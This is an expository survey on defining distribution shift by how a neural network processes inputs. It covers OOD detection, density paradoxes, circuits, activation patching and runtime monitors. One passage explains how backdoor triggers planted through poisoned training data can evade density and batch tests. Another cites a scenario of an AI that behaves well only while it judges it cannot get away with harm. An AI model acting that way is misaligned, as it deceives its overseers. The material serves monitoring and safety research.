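# Defining distribution shift by the mechanisms a model uses rather than by input features

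## Distribution shift, monitoring and the inside of a neural network

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it is later used on. An input is in distribution if it is typical of some reference set, usually the training data, and out of distribution (OOD) if it is not. Whether an input is typical depends on the measure. Common measures compare inputs by their pixels, their words or summary statistics of either. A newer proposal is to compare how the model processes them, which draws on the statistics of changing data and the study of computations inside neural networks.

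### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer, or label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of the two, for instance how often a certain kind of picture turns up together with the label "dog". It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, sorts the standard shifts by which factor changes and which stays fixed. The factors include P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y), the probability of an input given its label.

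In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of what a cough meant before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of infected people cough and 10% of everyone else does. If one person in a thousand has the virus, about 0.6% of coughing people are infected. If one in twenty has it, 24% are. A model fitted to the earlier period would badly underestimate infection among coughing people in the later one, even though no single patient looks unusual.

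Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. For example, "a coke" means one brand in some places and any fizzy drink in others, so the right response to the same order depends on the region. Researchers use the names for types of shift inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues give the arrival of a new class of object as an example of label shift, while Valdenegro-Toro classifies it as covariate shift, so it is safer to identify a shift by which factor of the joint distribution changes than by its name.

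Models fail under covariate shift even though the right answer to each input has not changed. Piratla explains this by dividing an input's features into those with a stable relation to the label and those that correlate with it only by accident of the sample. A model fitted to limited data may rely on features of the second kind, which researchers call shortcuts. In an old anecdote that Piratla retells, a model separated photographs of forests with tanks from photographs of forests without them. It did well on pictures held back for testing but no better than chance in the field, because the tank pictures came from a cloudy day and the others from clear days, and the model had gone by brightness. Piratla also cites measurements of speech recognisers, which had a word error rate of 4% on American English and between 11% and 55% on Indian-accented English.

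### Monitors, thresholds and AUROC

A monitor is a procedure that scores inputs, or batches of inputs, while a model is in use and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and divided monitoring into stages. Staff first choose a metric, a baseline and a threshold. Software then collects data from the running system, compares it with the baseline and sends an alert if the difference exceeds the threshold. After an alert, someone has to find the cause and choose a response, such as repairing a data feed or retraining the model.

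Accuracy is the natural thing to monitor, but measuring it requires labels, which in production arrive late or never. Sometimes the response to a prediction prevents the label from being observed. If a bank refuses every loan that its model marks as risky, nobody learns which applicants would have repaid. Monitors therefore rely on substitutes, such as a change in the inputs or in the mix of predictions. As Naveed and colleagues point out, a change in the predictions does not by itself establish that the model has got worse. There is little evidence on how well monitors work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production. After three workshops on the subject, the US standards agency NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods.

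Valdenegro-Toro writes the score as s(x, f) because it may depend on the model f as well as the input x. The alarm sounds when s(x, f) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that set off the alarm, and the detection rate is the share of shifted inputs that do. Lowering λ can raise both rates but never reduces either, so a claim about one means little without the other. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise engineers to specify a detector by its false alarm rate at a given detection rate.

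Suppose three normal inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two shifted inputs have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 catches both shifted inputs but raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.7 raises no false alarms but misses one shifted input. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold λ varies. It equals the probability that a random shifted input scores above a random normal one. In this example, the shifted input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

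AUROC depends on which cases the researcher counts as positive. A detector may be good at finding shifted inputs and poor at finding the model's mistakes, since a model often gets shifted inputs right. Even when the AUROC is high, the scores of positive and negative cases can overlap. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing, and used the spread of its predicted probabilities as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, yet some items of clothing received very low scores and some malformed digits received high ones.

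### Inside a small network

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which uses weights set by training to turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Most networks have far too many activations to follow by hand, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes some exceptions built at OpenAI. The researchers trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. One of the tasks they examined was closing a string. Python lets a programmer open quoted text with either a single or a double quotation mark, and the closing mark has to match.

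These models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a vector. That vector changes from layer to layer, and the sequence of its values is the residual stream, which Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe as the model's running state for the token. Layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it:

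new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a block of simple units called neurons that works on one position in the text at a time. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at that position and each earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, uses them to average a third quantity, the value, across those positions, and adds the result to the current position's stream.

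In the string-closing network, the first MLP writes two signals at the opening quotation mark, one that is positive for either kind of mark and one that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, shows that one neuron in this circuit fires on double quotes and another on single quotes. These two neurons are enough to build both signals, because the sum of their responses detects a mark and the difference gives its type. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Where the string must end, the head therefore attends mainly to the opening mark and copies its type, and the sign of the copied number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

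Those parts make up a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges, that jointly contributes to some behaviour. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To test whether circuits like this are sufficient for their tasks, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside them at its average activation, and the models still performed the tasks. To test whether the circuits are necessary, they froze the circuit nodes instead, and performance collapsed. In a comparable ordinary model, without the sparsity constraint, the same pruning procedure left circuits roughly 16 times as large.

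An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input, or a component of the model, contributed to an output. In the string task, the opening mark should score high among the tokens, and the layer-10 head should score high among the components. A common shortcut for computing these scores is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one number changes slightly. Barez and colleagues warn that input attributions show which parts mattered but not how the model used them, and that different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction.

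### Activation patching

Patching is a more direct test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which is easy to apply to the string task. The experimenter runs the model on a line of code whose string opens with a double quotation mark and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on the same line with a single quotation mark, but replaces the output of the layer-10 head with the saved value. If the model now predicts a double mark, that output was enough to carry the type of quotation mark. The size of the effect is the change in some measure of the model's output, such as the gap between its scores for the two closing marks.

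The same operation works on large models. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they copy in a single activation, taken at layer 20 from the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris" instead.

Activation patching tests different things depending on its direction. Copying an activation from a run that works into one that does not tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disabling one changes nothing, and a search for necessary components will miss both.

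The choice of prompts matters just as much, because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between them. In the string task, swapping the "any quotation mark" signal between the two runs should have little effect because the signal is positive in both, even though the circuit cannot work without it. Finding that signal would require a comparison prompt with no opening quotation mark.

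### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use "mechanism" for a computation inside the model that produces an output, and a circuit is one way of describing it. Causal statisticians were already using the word for the conditional distribution of a variable X_i given its direct causes PA_i, which *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) writes as P(X_i | PA_i). A mechanism shift is then a difference in that distribution between two settings, and *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses the term this way. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) work from the hypothesis that a distribution shift usually comes from changes in a few mechanisms while the rest stay the same.

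The process that produces the data and the computation inside the model can change separately. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the way bodies are turned into images changes. This is a mechanism shift in the causal sense, whether or not the hospital uses AI. A network that reads the scans may still process the new images just as it did the old ones. If the hospital instead keeps its scanner and retrains the network on the same images, the network may end up with a different computation. From here on, "mechanism" means a computation inside the model.

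### The question

Gao and colleagues analyzed a second circuit, which decides whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. The average shrinks in a long list, so the researchers expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. These lists are unusual in length, but they may not be unusual when judged by the mechanism the model uses, since it counts brackets as it always does and gets too small a number.

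"In distribution" could be defined to mean that the model processes an input in a familiar way, whatever the input looks like. A monitor built on that definition could let through a strange-looking input that the model handles as usual, and could flag an ordinary-looking one that sets off a different computation. Tests on inputs alone can get both cases wrong. The definition needs a measure of familiarity, which could be based on anything from raw activations to whole circuits. Any such measure has to predict failures better than a comparison of inputs would, and it needs a rule for when two computations count as the same. The bracket counter is a problem for all of these measures, because it reaches the wrong answer through a familiar computation.

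## Shift defined by the inputs, and where it misleads

The input-based definition has one form for single inputs and another for batches. For a single input, an engineer fits a probability density p(x) to the reference set and calls x out of distribution when p(x) is below a threshold. A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so a measurement with a density of 1.8 near 0.9 has about a 0.018 chance of landing in an interval of width 0.01 around that value. The monitor's score is s(x) = −log p(x), which rises as the density falls and does not depend on the model f.

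Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state the problem as a hypothesis test on one observation. The null hypothesis is that x came from the reference distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q in a family of candidates. Engineers seldom know what belongs in that family, so they set the threshold from the normal data alone, for instance by letting 95% of normal inputs pass. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability. The density rule picks the region where the density is highest, and that choice needs a justification.

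For a batch, the engineer runs a two-sample test of whether the new inputs and the reference inputs could have come from the same distribution. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, collect the common tests in a software toolbox. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many features together. It uses a function k that gives a high value to similar inputs:

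MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from the reference set and y and y′ from the new batch. The result is near zero if inputs resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own. A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell reference inputs from new ones. If the classifier beats chance on held-out examples, the two groups differ. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that classical tests can lose power on high-dimensional data. A batch of images may therefore pass a test that would have caught an equally large change in a single measurement.

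### Density depends on the coordinates

Let x be the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and let its density be p(x) = 2x, so bright pixels are common. A pixel at 0.9 has density 1.8, and a pixel at 0.3 has density 0.6. A density threshold flags the dark pixel first.

Now suppose another engineer stores the same brightness as z = x⁴. This loses no information, since anyone can recover x from z. The density changes, though, according to the change-of-variables formula for an invertible map z = f(x):

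p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The derivative f′(x) measures how much the map stretches the scale near x. The density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. For z = x⁴ the derivative is 4x³, so the new density is 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²). The bright pixel now has a density of about 0.62 and the dark one about 5.6, so the threshold flags the bright pixel first. If the engineer had stored x² instead, every pixel would have a density of exactly 1 and the method could not rank them.

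Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible map can give points essentially any ranking by density. Let s(x) be the desired new density at each point, where s is continuous and stays above some positive number. A map whose derivative is p(x)/s(x) produces this density, because dividing p(x) by that derivative gives s(x). Setting s(x) = 1 gives the map z = x². For data with many dimensions, changing one of them is enough. Requiring a standard overall distribution does not prevent the problem, because in two or more dimensions there is always an invertible map that preserves the distribution and swaps the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly.

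The usual coordinates for storing images are also somewhat arbitrary, even though nobody designs them to fool a detector. They depend on how manufacturers tuned the sensor and how software compressed or resized the picture. Le Lan and Dinh also construct a failure in plain red-green-blue values, where the density is known exactly. Their pixels are nearly all close to black, with a few white ones and a few in one shade of dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. The white pixels are rare but occupy such a small region of colour space that their density is about 0.001, the same as for the black ones. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so the threshold flags only the grey pixels.

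A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because changing coordinates divides both by the same factor, which cancels. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) is also the best possible score when both distributions are known. But using it requires specifying p_out. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that if foreign data spread evenly over the space, p_out is constant and ranking by low density gives the best achievable AUROC. Using plain density therefore assumes that anomalies spread evenly in the data's original coordinates, and this assumption depends on the coordinates because data spread evenly over x are not spread evenly over x⁴.

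### The likelihood anomaly

Generative models learn the distribution of their training data, and several kinds can compute a density for any input. Researchers had long proposed using that density to screen a classifier's inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that maps images to simple random noise, so the change-of-variables formula gives the density of each image. The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

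The model gave the house numbers a higher density than unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind of data it was trained on. The researchers measured this in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Since each image consists of 3,072 numbers, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise gave handwritten digits (MNIST) a higher density than clothing, at 1.833 bits against 2.958. The whole range of scores had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher density.

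Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that this should not have surprised anyone. For example, the training data might come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the foreign data have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the correct density for the training data, the average log density is then about −1.42 for the training data and −0.92 for the foreign data. The foreign points score higher because they cluster at the peak. In many dimensions, hardly any samples from the training distribution fall near the peak. Samples from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions nearly all lie about 55 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre.

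The same distinction between density and probability explains why a model that assigns such high density to house numbers never generates one. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a region's probability is roughly its density times its volume. Suppose a model has a main cluster and a second cluster with a thousandth of the probability. If the second cluster has the same shape but is ten thousand times as thin in one direction, its peak is about ten times as dense, yet the model samples from it about once in a thousand draws. The researchers found evidence for this account in flows and in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The account also fits the one-way pattern, since the effect appears when the foreign images are simpler than the training images.

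Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced much of the effect to backgrounds. For the clothing model, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood, and images of digits are mostly black. Their remedy was to train a second model on copies of the training data with some of the values replaced at random. The noise destroys shapes but leaves general statistics such as the amount of background. The score is then

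log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value marks an input as foreign. On clothing against digits, AUROC rose from 0.089, far worse than chance, to 0.994. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers it rose from 0.095 to 0.931. The gain was smaller on DNA from bacteria, from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on separate foreign datasets, so these results draw on some advance knowledge of what foreign data look like.

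Other researchers subtracted a measure of image complexity taken from a standard compression program. Zhang and Wischik show that this is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor serving as the second model. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a third approach, typicality, which flags inputs whose log density is too far above or below the average. This catches inputs whose density is too high, but it still depends on the choice of coordinates.

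The anomaly persists in newer models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) still describes the anomaly as common in flows. Kim's remedy adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to a stored bank of normal examples, so detection depends partly on a second measure of similarity.

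Better density models may not help. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with normal data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring points by the true density of the normal data makes −2 and 2 equally suspicious and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Scoring them by a badly wrong model centred far to the left makes larger values more suspicious throughout and gives 0.92, the best possible. The paper also reports that deliberately worsening a density model fitted to image features made it steadily better at detecting foreign images.

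### Shifts that do no harm

A batch test can correctly detect a change in the inputs that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. Guan and Zhou studied this with PathGen-CLIP, a vision-language model that other researchers had trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. The model labels a patch of tissue as tumour or normal by comparing the image with a written description of each. Guan and Zhou kept the model frozen and gave it patches from five hospitals that weren't involved in its training. Three hospitals that shared a type of scanner supplied a reference set of 33,560 patches. The other two used different scanners.

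The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half of them tumours, from each of the two new hospitals and measured how far each batch lay from the reference set. They divided each result by the average for batches drawn from the reference set, so a score of 25 means 25 times the normal variation. Besides MMD, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one sample must move to turn it into the other, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the reference data in each direction. They judged the model by its AUROC for telling tumours from normal tissue.

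| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance, relative to normal variation | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to normal variation | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in the model's AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Two of the measures did not distinguish between the hospitals, and the third showed a larger shift at the hospital where the model improved slightly. A classifier two-sample test also easily distinguished both hospitals from the reference set. Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it measures the size of a change but not whether the change helps or hurts. The model's confidence was more informative, since its predictions moved on average towards 50% at the first hospital and away from 50% at the second.

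The 40 batches cover only two new hospitals and one model, so the study shows that large harmless shifts occur, but not how often they do. The only image features that Guan and Zhou describe recording are the model's own embeddings, lists of 512 numbers that the network computes from each patch. Their "input" shift therefore seems to be a shift in the model's representation of the inputs. If so, the result also counts against the idea that looking inside the model is enough to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

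Knowing whether a single input is out of distribution is also not enough to tell whether the model will classify it correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by using the known origin of each image, and found that the detector would still reject many images the model classified correctly and accept some the model got wrong.

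### Small details that change the output

Some failures come from changes that move an input only a small distance. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, a square of three by three pixels changes 27 of the 3,072 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the square moves the image by a Euclidean distance of at most √27, or about 5.2. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves it by about 5.5. The brightening would hardly affect most classifiers, whereas the square can switch the output to whatever the attacker chose.

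Jaziri and colleagues make a similar point about adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. These are nearly identical to normal inputs but produce very different activations. A model that uses a shortcut can fail even on unaltered inputs. For example, the tank detector that relied on brightness would fail on an ordinary photograph of a tank on a sunny day.

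Whether an exact density would catch a trigger depends on the reference set. A white square in that corner should be very improbable in clean data, but attackers often plant a backdoor by slipping triggered examples into the training data. If the training data are the reference set, the trigger is then part of what counts as normal. A batch test may also miss a rare trigger, since the averages for the whole batch barely move if only one input in a thousand contains it.

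Every test that reduces an input to one number misses some distribution shifts, and Jaziri and colleagues build on an earlier proof of this. Suppose that, among inputs with the same score, some become more frequent and others less, while their total probability stays the same. This changes the distribution of inputs without changing the distribution of scores, so the test raises alarms only at its false alarm rate. The proof covers any score that is a function of the input, including scores that a monitor computes from a model's activations.

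### Language models

It is hard even to say what the input-based definition means for large language models. Their developers often do not disclose the training text, so outsiders cannot fit a density to it or draw a sample for a two-sample test. Even when the text is available, there is too much of it for anyone to know what it covers.

Checking whether a prompt is absent from the training data is not a useful way to identify distribution shift, because nearly every long prompt is absent. If a writer has ten reasonable choices for each next word, there are 10⁵⁰ reasonable passages of 50 words, while a training set of ten trillion words contains at most about 10¹³ passages of that length. Almost all reasonable 50-word prompts are therefore new to the model, yet it handles most of them without trouble.

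A language model does assign a probability to any text, by multiplying together its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Text is discrete, so the argument about stretching coordinates does not carry over directly. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices still affect the result, including how software splits text into tokens and which language the writer uses. Each extra token also multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long prompts look improbable merely because they are long. Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but leaves a problem like the one with black pixels. Ren and colleagues suggest that text, too, has a background of very common words and a part that carries the meaning. A high average may reflect the background alone. Once developers train a model further to follow instructions, its probabilities also no longer estimate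 how common a text was in the original training data.

For image classifiers, researchers often rely on a list of classes to define shift. Ren and colleagues count an input as out of distribution if its true class is not among those the classifier learned. A general-purpose language model has no such list. A question about an election held last week may use only ordinary words but require facts that were not in the model's training data. A simple sum spelled out in alternating capitals looks odd but may be no harder than usual.

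The practical solution is to choose another reference set. Guan and Zhou did this for their pathology model, reasoning that buyers of commercial products usually cannot get the training data. They used data from hospitals where the model was already assumed to work as expected. For a language model, the equivalent would be a collection of prompts for which staff have checked the answers. An alarm would then mean that a prompt differs from the ones staff checked. Staff can at least verify that difference, though they still have to decide how to measure it.

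### What input tests can do

An input test needs no access to the model, so it can run on a product whose maker reveals nothing about its internals, reject an input before the model processes it, and keep working when the operator replaces the model. The shift at the second new hospital did not harm PathGen-CLIP's performance, but the same scanner might cause the next model to fail, so staff would want to know that the images had changed.

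Input tests can also detect changes that barely affect the model's processing. A network can be trained to tell cats from dogs without learning what distinguishes animals from aircraft. As Li and colleagues point out, it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains the features it uses. Its processing could then look normal, while a comparison of the pictures themselves might detect the difference. Jaziri and colleagues give the example of a few black pixels added to an image, which are plainly anomalous in the input but barely change the model's internal representation.

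Experiments by Ren and colleagues on bacterial DNA show that this advantage can be large enough to measure. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria, and a classifier will assign each of these sequences to some known class. Ren and colleagues trained on classes discovered before 2011 and tested on classes discovered after 2016. Their likelihood ratio, computed from the sequences alone, reached an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.695 for the combined confidence of 20 classifiers. A distance measured in a classifier's last layer reached 0.525, which is close to chance.

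## Shift defined by how the model processes the input

A test based only on the input gives the same result for every model trained on the same data, even though two such models can fail on different inputs. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor is meant to flag untrustworthy outputs from a particular model, so the definition of "out of distribution" has to involve that model.

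Adding the model's answer to the definition of shift is not enough to capture how the model processes the input. Magesh and colleagues ask whether a new input and its true label could be one of the input-answer pairs that the model produces. During use the true label is unknown, so the monitor has to substitute the model's prediction. If the model was right on nearly all its training examples, its answers there match the labels, and the definition again does not depend on the model. A monitor therefore needs other quantities that the model computes, such as its activations.

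### The general form

Let φ_f(x) be a processing summary, meaning any record of how the model f handled the input x. Let R be the reference set. The proposal is then:

x is in distribution for f, relative to R, when φ_f(x) is typical of φ_f(R)

"Typical" needs an exact meaning, and Magesh and colleagues use one called a conformal p-value. A score turns each summary into a single number, which should be higher for stranger summaries. The engineer computes the score for n reference inputs held back for this purpose, and then for the new input x:

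p = (1 + number of reference inputs that score at least as high as x) / (1 + n)

If nine of 999 reference inputs score at least as high as x, then p = 10/1000 = 0.01. An alarm that fires whenever p is 0.01 or less will fire on at most 1% of inputs from the same distribution as the reference inputs, averaged over possible reference sets. This limit on false alarms holds for any φ, even one that records random noise. Magesh and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the foreign inputs, so the monitor's usefulness depends on the choice of φ.

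Some candidates use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and many match a recognisable concept.

| What φ records | Two inputs count as alike when |
|---|---|
| The input itself, φ_f(x) = x | their pixels or words are alike |
| The prediction | the model gives them the same answer |
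| Activations | a layer produces similar numbers for both |
| SAE features | the same learned features are active for both |
| Attributions | the same parts contributed similar amounts to the output |
| Circuit | the same components and connections produce the output |
| Reasons for the output | the same explanation accounts for both outputs |

The input-based definition in the top row is therefore a special case. Advocates of the other rows disagree about which record matters. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use SAE features to extend "out of distribution" from input data to a model's internal computation. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) argues that activations are the wrong thing to measure because distribution shift reroutes the computation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* measures how well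 trusted examples can explain an output. This fits Paul Christiano's proposal, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, to look for inputs that the model handles for unusual reasons.

A shift can change a model's attributions without changing the distribution of its predictions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that adds two numbers. In training, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in use the ranges swap. The sums have the same distribution as before, so monitoring predictions does not reveal the shift. Monitoring attributions does, because the first number now contributes one unit more on average and the second one unit less.

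### An example from aircraft landing

Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, lists three things to monitor while a model runs: its input, its output and its internal "situation representation". Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor for the internal representation. Their network locates the corners of a runway in an image taken during the approach. They expressed its activations in terms of a dictionary of 512 directions, found with an older method than an SAE. They classified a direction as content, such as runway edges, if it was active about equally often in images from four sources. They classified the rest as style, such as the colours of one satellite service.

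Under Valentin and colleagues' definition, an input is within the model's scope if the content features that the output relies on are present. The monitor records only which directions are active. Using about 34 of the 512 directions, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 at distinguishing crops that contained the runway from crops of the same images that left out all four of its corners. This tests whether the runway is in the picture. They did not test whether the monitor picks out runway images on which the network makes large errors, which a pilot would need to know.

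Other researchers define the boundary by the model's errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. They concede that this definition is purely theoretical because applying it requires the right answer for every input. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and prefers a definition based on the model's performance. A summary of how the model processes an input is practical because it needs no labels, but it is useful only to the extent that it predicts the model's errors.

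Which of two detectors performs better can depend on what they are meant to detect. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared two detectors by the share of foreign images that pass when 95% of normal images pass. The detector based on the model's confidence did 27.54% worse than the one based on gradients when all images from the familiar classes counted as normal, but 16.55% better when only the images that the model classified correctly counted as normal.

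Dario and colleagues would keep the term "out of distribution" for inputs. Unusual activations can come from an unusual input or from a model that processes an ordinary one incorrectly, and staff cannot tell which from the alarm alone. Stating which measure is used each time settles the vocabulary, but staff still have to find the cause of the alarm.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for defining shift by processing starts from the premise that failures come from how the model processes an input. An input affects the output only through the computation the model performs on it, so the input's appearance matters only if it changes that computation.

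The objection is that whether an output is wrong depends on the world as well as the model. Mougan and colleagues mention models that predict what people will buy. Buying habits changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, so such a model could process a customer's record exactly as before but now make a wrong prediction.

The argument also needs the premise that similar processing makes past performance informative. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained the motivation on the podcast AXRP (2023). An AI system might behave well in training only because it keeps checking whether it could get away with harm and concludes each time that it could not. Its good record would then be little evidence of how it would behave in a situation where it could. Xu wants some guarantee that the system uses the same kinds of mechanisms on new inputs as on old ones.

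Some evidence suggests that image models reuse mechanisms when their inputs shift. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a search for the circuit behind each class of image, first in a standard set of photographs and then in shifted images of the same classes. The circuits for each class had a similar core across datasets, though overlap varied widely on a dataset of anomalous objects. Some of this agreement follows from the search method, which favours stable components.

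A reused mechanism can still fail, as the bracket counter did on long lists. A component can also change its role. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings with equal numbers of each in the wrong order.

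Some models applied the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These models cannot have relied on that rule for the familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. The researchers suspect the rule comes from a circuit that the models learned early in training and later suppressed only on familiar data.

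They also found attention heads that tracked nesting on the familiar strings. Among one type, 25% switched to the opposite set of positions on the new strings. A monitor that checked only whether the same heads were active would miss this. Forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the effects on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.24. Experiments on the reference set may therefore reveal little about which mechanisms matter elsewhere.

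The remaining premise is that someone can measure the model's internals well enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of methods for identifying computations inside networks, lists poor performance under distribution shift as a limitation of the field. The tools may be least reliable on the inputs where monitoring most depends on them. Researchers also dispute whether anyone can tell two mechanisms apart in general.

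Even a sound measurement of how a model processes its input may not track the model's accuracy. Valentin and colleagues compared their landing network, which began from a pretrained model, with one trained from scratch. The two relied on content features to nearly the same degree (82% and 80%), but the median error was 1.9 pixels for the pretrained network and 3.2 pixels for the one trained from scratch.

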